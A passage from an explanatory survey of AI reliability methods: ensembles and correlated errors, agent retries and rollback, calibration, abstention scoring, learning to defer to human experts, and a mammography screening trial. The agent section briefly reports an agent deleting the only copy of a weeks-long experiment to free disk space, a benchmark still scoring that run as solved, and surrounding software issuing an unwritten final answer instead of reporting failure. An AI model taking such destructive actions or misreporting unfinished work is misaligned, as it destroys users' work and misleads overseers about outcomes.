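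Group DRO may have performed poorly because it protects groups present in the training data, whereas the animal and cancer tests used images from cameras and hospitals absent from that data. The study is also partly dated, since it covered only image classifiers and its good results for ensembles do not carry over easily to language models.

### When several models are better than one

The simplest ensemble takes a majority vote. Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. If the models all fail on the same cases, the vote is right only 80% of the time.

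Adding more voters does not solve this problem. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) considers N models with the same accuracy p and an average correlation ρ (rho) between their successes. The variance of the share of correct votes is

[p(1 − p)/N] × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

If the models are independent, ρ is zero and the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows. If ρ is positive, the variance levels off at p(1 − p)ρ as more models are added to the vote.

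Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

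In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select it. Counting weaker models' answers equally put voting at a disadvantage, but a developer who already knows which model is best has little reason to query the others.

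Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that any method that selects one of several models' answers can have an accuracy of at most 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that all the models get wrong. On one mathematics test, 67 models all failed the same 5.2% of problems, which limits accuracy to 94.8%, though this estimate rests on only 17 problems. Chen also tested four programs that choose which model should answer each question, and none clearly beat always using the best model.

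Choosing models that fail differently helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares ensembles selected for diversity with others of similar ability. The diverse ensembles gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks and more right answers on nine. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, where they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but also 1.2 fewer right ones, because they left more questions unanswered.

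A developer can also take a vote among several answers from one model. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a gain of 17.9 points from this method on school mathematics problems, along with later evidence that the gain shrinks as models improve. The method needs the answers to vary, so it does not work at temperature zero, where answers are repeatable.

### Keeping an agent's errors from spreading

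Even at 99% success per step, an agent would complete only 60.5% of 50-step tasks (0.99⁵⁰) if its errors were independent. If a check caught every failed step and the agent could retry that step once with the same chance of success, only one step in 10,000 would fail, and the agent would complete 99.5% of tasks. If the check caught only half the failures, the agent would complete 77.6%, so the value of retries depends heavily on the quality of the check.

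An agent's errors in a long task are not independent of one another. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independence a useful starting assumption but not a confirmed law, since runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In the runs with labels for every step, a wrong step made the next one 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Agents completed the task in only 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake. Software agents often recovered because their environment gave detailed feedback, while computer-use agents tended to notice the error but stay stuck.

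Better checks could catch many of these errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but usually no agent acted on it. The researchers concluded that an independent judge with this evidence could have caught most of the failures. However, they did not test such a judge on the runs, and they relied on a language model to label them.

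Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to find mistakes in agents' work and used it to pick the best of several attempts at each task. The success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on a test of computer use, from 75.6% to 78.0% on software engineering and from 50.1% to 53.2% on biological data analysis. Leading general-purpose models found the first mistake in fewer than a third of runs. Picking the best of several attempts suits work in an isolated copy of a system, but not a task in which every attempt sends a real payment.

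An agent can also return to an earlier point in the same attempt. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the agent's working record and files at each step. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier point, restores both and continues with a note on what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, two models completed more work this way than by carrying on or by starting again with notes. Agents in the test learned which requirement they had failed first, and real work may not offer feedback this clear. The note is probably important. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state alone would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 runs, because in most of the others the agent would have repeated the same faulty plan.

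Restoring files does not recall an email or reverse a payment, and a careless retry may send the payment twice. Ordinary software prevents duplicate payments by attaching a key to each request, so the recipient can ignore repeats. An agent writes its request anew for each attempt, and Wang and colleagues point out that a key derived from the original wording may no longer match. The software around the agent therefore needs its own record of the actions that have already taken effect.

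When retries fail, a safe fallback stops the agent, limits further harm and notifies a person that the task is unfinished. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, a content filter shut down the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written instead of reporting the task as unfinished.

Safeguards can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. When Zhuang and colleagues added a reviewer that blocked actions it classified as unsafe, one of their two models did markedly worse than without it. But completion rates leave out some of the harm that safeguards are meant to prevent. In one run Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent freed disk space by deleting the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute, and the benchmark still scored the task as solved.

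## Making stated confidence accurate and declining doubtful cases

Even a steady system makes mistakes, but its users can limit the damage if it reports how likely each answer is to be right and declines the cases it would probably get wrong. For example, a doctor who accepts advice given with more than 86% confidence does well only if that advice is right at least 86% of the time.

### Calibration and discrimination

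Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other probability she gives. Discrimination is how well a confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten of equal width, and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. A common measure of discrimination is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. AUC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for one no better than chance.

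The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The table compares three invented models that each answer 100 questions and get 70 right.

| | Flat model | Overconfident model | Informative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 70% on every answer | 100% on the 70 right answers, 90% on the 30 wrong ones | 90% on 60 answers (54 right), 40% on the other 40 (16 right) |
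| ECE | 0 | 0.27 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.243 | 0.15 |

The flat model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. The overconfident model separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but a user who trusts its stated 90% will accept 30 wrong answers. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) describes a model with neither property, which got 8 of 12 factual questions right and reported confidence near 100% on all of them.

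The Brier score rewards honesty. If an answer is right with probability q, a model that states p has an expected score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p equals q. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the score for this reason. On its four-option questions, a model that guesses at random and states 25% scores 0.1875. The benchmark treats a refusal as such a guess, because leaving refusals out would flatter models that refuse the hardest questions.

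### Correcting confidence after training

Temperature scaling is a simple way to improve calibration. A classifier gives each option k a score z_k and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).

The temperature T is normally 1. After training, the developer chooses the value of T that gives the lowest log-loss on held-out cases. An overconfident model needs a T above 1, which pulls the probabilities closer together. With two options scored 4 and 0, confidence in the first is 98% when T is 1 and 88% when T is 2. Changing T doesn't change the order of the options, so accuracy stays the same.

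Such rescaling does little for discrimination. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) asked the language model Qwen3-14B whether its own answers to trivia questions were true, and measured its confidence by how strongly it favored "True" over "False". They then used 500 held-out questions to fit a variant of temperature scaling with a slope and an offset. The Brier score improved from 0.314 to 0.189, but AUC stayed at 0.779. Training a separate scorer on answers marked right or wrong raised AUC to 0.852.

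### Getting a confidence score from a language model

One way to estimate a model's confidence is to use the probability it gave to each token it wrote. These probabilities need no extra computation, but they depend on the wording as well as the facts. A model that splits its probability between "Queens, New York" and "New York City" looks unsure even though the answers agree. Reinforcement learning, which rewards models for good responses, can also make the probabilities less reliable. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models are often well calibrated before this stage, after pretraining has taught them to imitate a large body of text.

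Any model can be asked to state its confidence, but the figure is often uninformative. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that models from different families consistently gave high confidence to wrong answers. When they said they did not know, their confidence was almost always near zero, so the number added little to what they had already said. A model may also fail to act on its stated confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tests for this by penalizing errors and comparing a model's actual score with the score it would get by following its stated confidence.

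Agreement among sampled answers depends less on wording. The developer asks the same question several times with some randomness and groups the answers by meaning. Semantic entropy, a common version of this method, is low when most answers fall into one group. Sampling multiplies the computation needed and misses errors that the model repeats every time, such as a popular misconception.

A developer who has answers marked right or wrong can also train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether an answer is correct. A probe takes little compute to run, but results vary. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a probe the most consistent of four methods. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues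 (2026) tested a probe on multiple-choice questions. It let a model answer only 5% of them, while using the probability of the chosen option let the model answer 85% with the same error target.

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, scored several signals from 0 to 1 on how well they separated mathematics problems the small model Qwen3-4B could solve from those it could not. The lowest token probability in an answer scored 0.76, agreement among five answers 0.78 and semantic entropy 0.75. A version of the model trained to judge whether it could solve each problem, without first writing out a solution, scored 0.80.

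Another trained version offered to solve 82.4% of the problems, close to the 81.8% it could actually solve. But it often chose the wrong ones, so only 79.0% of its decisions were right, compared with 87.8% for the best version. A model can therefore offer to solve about the right share of problems while being poor at identifying which ones it can solve.

### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a system answers when its confidence score reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, lowers risk too. A risk-coverage curve plots the risk at each level of coverage.

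All three invented models have a 30% risk at full coverage. The informative model can cut this to 10% by answering only the 60 questions on which it is 90% confident. The overconfident model can answer 70 questions with no errors if the developer sets the threshold at 95%. The flat model gains nothing from abstaining, because any threshold makes it answer every question or none. Useful abstention therefore depends on discrimination, and a developer can make up for poor calibration by choosing the threshold on held-out data.

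A single score is a poor way to compare systems that abstain at different rates. Zhang and colleagues imagine a cautious model that attempts 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right, and a bolder one that attempts 80% and gets 90% of them right. Out of all questions, the cautious model answers 4.95% correctly and 0.05% incorrectly, while the bolder one answers 72% correctly and 8% incorrectly. Neither the share of right answers nor the share of wrong ones shows which model is better at abstaining, because the bolder model might do just as well as the cautious one if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. A fair comparison therefore tests both models at the same coverage, meaning the share of questions they attempt.

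### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Suppose a developer wants at most 10% of the answers a system gives to be wrong. A threshold that just meets this target on held-out questions may have done so by luck. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a procedure that allows for this:

1. Run the finished model on held-out questions, and record its confidence in each answer and whether the answer was right.
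2. Fix a list of K candidate thresholds without looking at those results.
3. For each candidate, count the answers it lets through (n) and the errors among them (k), and calculate an upper bound on the true error rate.
4. Among the candidates whose bound is within the target, choose the one that lets through the most answers. If there are none, report that the model cannot meet the target.

A simple upper bound is

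k/n + √[ln(K/δ)/(2n)],

where δ (delta) is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With ten candidates and δ at 5%, 40 errors among 1,000 answers give a bound of 4% + 5.1% = 9.1%, which meets the 10% target. The same error rate among 500 answers gives 4% + 7.3% = 11.3%, which does not. An exact calculation, the Clopper–Pearson bound, is often less cautious and gives about 7% for the 500 answers.

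The bound includes K because trying more thresholds raises the chance that an unsafe one looks safe. Dong and Shinnou make this correction in their proof but omit it from their printed algorithm, which tries every observed score. The correction matters because a rule that takes the loosest threshold that looks safe on the calibration data can exceed its error target, as Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) showed with an exact example in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*.

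Even a correct guarantee applies only if future questions resemble the calibration questions. Salem and colleagues tested this on school science questions with a 10% error target. They set the threshold using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a set that was half hard. The error rate exceeded the target in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama-3.1-8B. Changing the prompt can also push errors above the target. When they asked Qwen3-4B to reason before answering but kept the old threshold, 20.3% of its answers were wrong. A new threshold reduced this to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%.

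A small calibration set causes further problems. Salem and colleagues also split 1,172 questions at random into calibration and test halves 500 times. Qwen3-4B exceeded the target error rate in 11% of trials, more than the 5% that the guarantee allows. Salem and colleagues blame the small number of calibration questions, but the test itself probably contributed, because their rule tried 100 thresholds without correcting for testing so many, and chance errors in the small test half could make a sound threshold appear to fail. With only 25 calibration questions, no threshold can pass, because the exact upper bound on the error rate is 11.3% even if every answer is right. The developer would need at least 29 answers, all correct.

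A single threshold can also meet the target on average while missing it for one group. A model that gives wrong answers to 8% of 900 patients and 28% of another 100 has an overall error rate of 10%. Separate thresholds can protect the smaller group, but each needs its own calibration data. When Salem and colleagues added thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions, neither Qwen3-4B nor Llama-3.1-8B exceeded the target in any of 500 trials. Coverage fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen and from 70% to 48% for Llama.

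### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues explain why language models so often guess instead of admitting that they do not know. Errors begin in pretraining because some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect a newly pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but developers then judge it by tests that discourage that answer.

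Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess has a chance of being right. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the other gave only partial credit.

They propose that each question's instructions state a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If an answer is right with probability p, giving it earns on average

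p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only above the stated confidence. The penalty is 1 point when t is 0.5, 3 points when t is 0.75 and 9 points when t is 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

The next table applies the rule with t = 0.75 to two ways of answering 1,000 questions.

| | Answers everything | Answers 700 |
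|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 665 |
| Wrong | 200 | 35 |
| Declined | 0 | 300 |
| Plain accuracy | 80% | 66.5% |
| Score at t = 0.75 | 800 − 3 × 200 = 200 | 665 − 3 × 35 = 560 |

The model that answers everything scores higher under ordinary grading, but the one that abstains scores much higher under the new rule. If the two are the same model with and without a threshold, it would have got 135 of the 300 declined questions right, or 45%. Declining them is therefore better whenever t is above 0.45.

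*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 factual questions. The models declined more questions as the stated confidence target rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points for each wrong answer, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

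The researchers also tried a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. It reduced errors but also accuracy, so ordinary grading would discourage developers from using it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, models with the safeguard scored higher at every penalty. With no penalty, they chose the better of their two answers instead of abstaining. This shows that the scoring rule can change which method looks better, but not that developers would train more reliable models if benchmarks changed.

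Other researchers have used similar incentives. The prompts in *I-CALM* (2026) offer 1 point for a right answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only above 70% confidence. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) deducts 4 points for each error, which sets the threshold at 80%, but does not tell the systems about the penalty. It therefore measures how products behave by default, whereas stating the rule also tests whether a model can adapt to the stakes.

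### Training a model to abstain or adding a threshold

A developer can train a model to abstain or use a threshold outside the model to determine when it abstains. Zhang and colleagues compared these approaches using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. One training method, R-Tuning, trains the model on examples in which "I don't know" is the right response to questions beyond its knowledge. The other two, TruthRL and UCPO, use reinforcement learning that assigns reward values to right answers, abstentions and errors.

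The threshold was adjusted so that each comparison had the same coverage, and was applied first to the original model and then to a version trained only to answer accurately. The table gives the average percentage of wrong answers, with confidence measured by a probe. The TruthRL row averages three reward settings.

| Method for training abstention | Trained to abstain | Original model with threshold | Accuracy-trained model with threshold |
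|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98 | 24.77 | 20.86 |
| TruthRL | 27.45 | 31.37 | 25.96 |
| UCPO | 31.96 | 26.14 | 22.55 |

Accuracy training followed by a threshold had the lowest average risk in all three comparisons. Its lead over TruthRL was only 1.5 percentage points, and it had lower risk in 17 of 27 individual comparisons. The lead came from the one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, TruthRL was slightly better on average.

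TruthRL beat the threshold on the original model mainly because its training improved the answers. The original model would have got about 84% of the questions TruthRL declined wrong, but a threshold based on semantic entropy was equally good at choosing which questions to decline. The threshold is also easier to adjust, since retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining moved its coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings.

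Terven and colleagues found a larger difference on trivia questions. One version of Qwen3-14B trained by reinforcement learning answered 31.0% of questions and got 25.7% of those wrong. The system that used their separately trained scorer with a threshold answered 30.9% and got 14.5% of those wrong. The scorer was trained on more questions, so the comparison was uneven.

The scorer did not transfer well to a second set of questions. It answered 9.5% of them and got 43% of those wrong, a worse score than it would have earned by declining everything. The automatic grading also rejected some right answers because of unexpected wording. A partial human review barely changed the result on the trivia questions and still showed no benefit on the second set.

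Reinforcement learning can work poorly here because it compares several responses to the same question. If the model answers every time, changing the confidence target shifts every reward by the same amount and leaves the comparison unchanged. Training can also damage the model's other abilities. Yang and colleagues found that models fine-tuned only on labels for which problems to attempt kept, on average, a third of their performance in mathematics, while those trained by reinforcement learning kept all of it.

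The evidence so far favours training for accuracy and adding a threshold, at least for short factual questions and fairly small models. Zhang and colleagues did not test larger models or agents.

### The loss to users from declined questions

A system that abstains more can be less useful, because someone still has to deal with the questions it declines. The model that answered 700 questions declined another 300, which avoided 165 errors but also withheld 135 right answers.

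The scoring rule can account for this extra work by deducting d points for each refusal. Answering then gives the higher expected score when p is above t − d(1 − t). With t at 0.75 and d at 0.5, the threshold falls from 75% to 62.5%. The model that answers 700 questions still scores 410, compared with 200 for the one that answers everything. Answering everything scores higher only if the deduction is more than 1.2 points per refusal.

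The right threshold therefore depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing a lift's capacity limit. A system can also give a less specific answer, leave out doubtful details or ask a question. Any of these may help the user more than a refusal. The Air Canada chatbot, for example, could have referred the customer to the airline's written policy.

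The objection is strongest when the model is weak. In Salem and colleagues' test, Gemma-3-4B could answer only 29% of the science questions while meeting the 10% error target. On a harder set, two other models declined almost every question. Because a threshold can withhold bad answers without making the model any better at producing good ones, developers should report coverage alongside the error rate.

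### Adoption by benchmarks and laboratories

Some benchmarks now penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) cites Kalai and colleagues' argument and measures both factual knowledge and the ability to abstain. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the benchmark's main index runs from −100 to 100, rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise declining. A score of zero means equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes the benchmark in its section on factual accuracy.

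Which model ranks first depends on the measure. In Artificial Analysis' results from spring 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, while Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%.

There is less evidence that laboratories choose their models this way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors than the older o4-mini by abstaining more often. Yet o4-mini scores slightly higher on plain accuracy, which developers still often use as the headline result for the same test. Composite rankings also still favour accuracy. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* reports that in November 2026, Artificial Analysis' overall index gave 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucinations.

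## Deciding which cases go to a person

A confidence threshold picks out the cases a model is likely to get wrong. In deferral, the system passes such a case to a person, whose answer becomes final. This helps only if the person does better than the model on that case, and low confidence alone does not show that. A model and a radiologist may both misread a blurred scan. In the photograph experiment by Mahmood and colleagues, people working alone named only 46% of the dogs correctly, so the system should not defer a photograph if the model has a 60% chance of naming the breed correctly. Deferral may also help when the model is 90% sure about a patient, if a doctor would almost certainly judge correctly because she knows something that the record leaves out.

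### The objective and the ideal rule

Researchers call the training of such systems learning to defer. In the accept-or-solve model, the user decides when to rely on advice, whereas here the system chooses who decides each case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, describe a system with two parts. A classifier gives an answer to each case, and a rejector determines whether that answer stands or the case goes to a person. Suppose every error counts as 1 and each use of the person's time counts as c. The loss on one case is then

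- 1 if the system keeps the case and the classifier is wrong, and 0 if the classifier is right;
- 1 + c if the system passes the case on and the person is wrong, and c if the person is right.

The aim is to minimise the average loss over all cases. For a case x, let p(x) be the probability that the classifier's best answer is right and q(x) the probability that the person is right. Keeping the case has an expected loss of 1 − p(x), and passing it on has an expected loss of 1 − q(x) + c. Passing it on is therefore at least as good when

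q(x) − c ≥ p(x).

If the person were equally accurate on every case, q(x) would be constant and this rule would reduce to a threshold on the model's confidence. Otherwise, the system must compare the model's confidence with q(x) for each case. This requires an estimate of how often the person is right on similar cases, but not a model of what she knows.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time overall, but only 65% of the time on the fifth of cases where its confidence is lowest. It must then be right on 96.25% of the rest. If the system passes the doubtful fifth to people who get 85% of those cases right, the overall accuracy is

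0.8 × 0.9625 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 94%.

The gain is 4 percentage points before counting the time people spend on referred cases. If each referral counts as a tenth of an error (c = 0.1), the gain falls to 2 points.

People's 85% accuracy on the referred cases may also be an average of very different rates. Suppose people are right on 98% of three quarters of these cases and on 46% of the remaining quarter, while the model is right on 65% of both kinds. If the model keeps the cases that people find hard, overall accuracy rises to about 95% and referrals fall from 20% to 15% of all cases. A confidence threshold cannot achieve this if the model is equally unsure about both kinds.

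### Training the model and the referral rule together

This loss is hard to train on because, like team utility, it stays flat and then jumps when an answer or a referral changes. Developers therefore need a smooth substitute. They also want it to be consistent, meaning that minimising the substitute also minimises the true loss, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

Mozannar and Sontag's substitute treats deferral as one more possible answer. A classifier that sorts cases into ten classes gets an eleventh output, "pass it on", and the eleven probabilities add up to 1. Leaving out the cost c, which needs only a small extension, the loss on a case is

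−log(probability of the right class) − log(probability of "pass it on"),

with the second term included only when the person got the case right. When the person was wrong, this is ordinary log-loss and training pushes the classifier towards the right class. When the person was right, training raises both outputs. At the minimum, the output for each class equals its true probability divided by 1 + q(x), and the output for "pass it on" equals q(x) divided by the same number. For a case in the example, with a model that is 65% likely to be right and a person who is 85% likely, the two outputs are 0.35 and 0.46. The system passes the case on, as the ideal rule requires.

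A simpler method trains the classifier alone, trains another model to predict when the person is right, and compares the two confidence scores. With perfect estimates, this also follows the ideal rule. But the classifier is also trained on cases that the person will handle anyway, which matters when the model is simple or the data are few. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who recognised five of ten kinds of image perfectly and guessed at the rest. With 2,000 training images, joint training gave 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for the simpler method. With the full training set, joint training led by only about one percentage point on average across simulated experts of varying skill.

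Deferral can also spread errors unfairly. Mozannar and Sontag combined a classifier for abusive tweets with a simulated moderator who was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets. The classifier alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English 23 percentage points more often than other tweets. When the simpler method chose which tweets to pass to the moderator, the gap grew to 45 points, although the moderator's gap was only 3.

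When several experts are available, the ideal rule passes a case to the one most likely to be right, provided that this expert is more likely to be right than the model. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding one "pass it on" output per expert causes problems in training. Cases that many experts get right receive extra weight, and all the outputs share a fixed total probability, so even adding an expert who duplicates another can change what the classifier learns. The paper's alternative, which gives each expert a separate yes-or-no output, did better in all 36 matched comparisons on a dataset of clothing images.

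Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, tested joint training with recorded answers from real people. Their system examines a case and then either answers alone or asks a person, which incurs a penalty. The usual approach trains the model for accuracy and then builds a policy for when to ask, but Wilder and colleagues trained both at once. During training, the policy gives each case a weight between 0 and 1 instead of a yes-or-no decision about asking. The system blends the two answers, giving the person's answer that weight and the model's answer the rest. It calculates the loss on this blend and adds the weight times the penalty for asking. When the weight is near 1, the model's answer hardly affects the loss, so training concentrates on the cases the model will have to answer alone.

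They also trained a version that estimates the value of information, the expected benefit of the person's answer, before asking for it. On a task of sorting galaxies into five classes, joint training of this version cut the total loss (errors plus a penalty for each query) by an average of 39% for the simplest model and 9% for larger ones. On the other task, finding breast cancer in images of lymph nodes, the average reduction was about 5% for the simplest model and at most 2% for larger ones. Gains were generally larger when a missed cancer counted twice as much as a false alarm.

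On the cancer images, joint training shifted the model's errors away from the images that pathologists found hard. Two visual features were enough to identify a group that contained just 10% of the images but more than 68% of the pathologists' errors. The separately trained model was wrong on 29% of this group, while the jointly trained model made no errors there but made more on another group, where the pathologists were almost perfect. However, there were only 127 images, so the hard group held about 13. The pathologists' answers also came from existing records, so the study did not test how they would respond to the system's actual queries.

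Wilder and colleagues got their best results by adopting the person's answer unchanged. That wastes information if the person's errors are predictable. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather forecast that tracks daily changes well but is always too warm. Its raw figures may not be worth buying, but they become useful once the system has learned to subtract the error. However, the system's first corrections are poor, so it may stop asking before it has learned better ones.

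### When the person's accuracy changes

The 94% in the worked example depends on people staying 85% accurate. If too many referrals overload them and their accuracy drops to 70%, overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9625 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 91%. Deferral then gains only 1 point, and with c at 0.1 the people's time outweighs that gain.

Developers often lack the data to estimate the person's accuracy. Training requires cases for which they have both the right answer and the person's answer, and collecting human answers for a large dataset is expensive. Mozannar and Sontag used 5,000 images that had human answers and 50,000 that did not, with a simulated person whose answers were drawn from those of real annotators. They trained a model on the smaller set to predict when the person would err, and used its predictions to fill in the missing data for the larger set. The combined system was right on 96.3% of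 test images and sent 48% of them to the person. Comparing separate confidence scores sent only 21% to the person and gave 95.1% accuracy, no better than the person alone at 95.2%.

Even plentiful old records can mislead, because they date from when people saw every kind of case. Once a system handles the easy cases itself, a person's average accuracy in those records overstates how well she will do on the rest. Estimating her accuracy separately for each kind of case solves part of the problem. But a steady run of hard cases may also change how she judges each one, for instance because she tires sooner or gets less practice at recognising what is normal.

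People's accuracy also varies within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The paper presents a system that accounts for how far the person is into a work session and whether their recent answers were right, and compares it with a standard system that assumes constant accuracy.

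On an image-sorting task, the new system was 0.9 to 3.3 points more accurate. The experts were simulated, with accuracy that rose and fell like that of three real annotators. When the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were 0.8 to 3.8 points, but with 200 answers per annotator, the smallest gain could be due to chance. On chest X-rays, AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.84. The radiologist was also simulated, and the researchers exaggerated the decline in accuracy over the day to make differences between the methods easier to see. No clinician or content moderator has yet worked with the system.

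Most of the gain in the image task came from learning the usual pattern of a session. The system kept nearly all of that gain without feedback on whether the person was right. Feedback matters more when the person departs from the usual pattern, but it is available only for cases that the system refers. A system that has stopped sending cases to a tired radiologist therefore gets no evidence of when she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest sending her an occasional case to check. They also warn that employers could use records of people's performance to monitor individual workers.

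Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer*, study a language model that can refer questions to experts with limited time. Each referral may also delay later ones, so the total penalty for referring a question grows with the queue. In their main test, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per question for each round of waiting, and the experts finish a question in 35% of rounds. Without the waiting penalty, the system should refer any answer that has less than a 75% chance of being right. With it, the threshold is at most 69%, even when the queue is empty, and it falls as the queue grows.

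Their system also has to estimate how accurate the model is at each level of confidence, using only the answers it refers to a person. If an estimate is too low, the system keeps referring those answers and the reviews correct it, but if an estimate is too high, the system stops referring them and the error persists. The researchers therefore used deliberately low estimates until they had enough reviews.

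The experiment measured confidence by how many of 20 sampled answers agreed. On medical exam questions this was a poor guide, since the language model Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time when all 20 answers agreed. A rule that treated the level of agreement as the probability of being right incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best learning method. The same rule was much more competitive on mathematics problems, where agreement was more informative. All the experts were simulated and always right, so the results concern how to ration expert time and could not show the drop in accuracy that overload causes in the worked example.

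### The Swedish mammography trial

The Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) tested a simpler division of labour on real patients. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammograms. This finds more cancers than a single reading, but many countries are short of breast radiologists. MASAI used an AI system to choose which examinations needed a second reader.

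In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI. In the AI-supported group, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score and always made the final decision. For scores of 8 to 10, they first read the images unmarked and could then see the AI's marks on suspicious spots. The AI flagged roughly the top 1% as extra high risk, and radiologists were instructed to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

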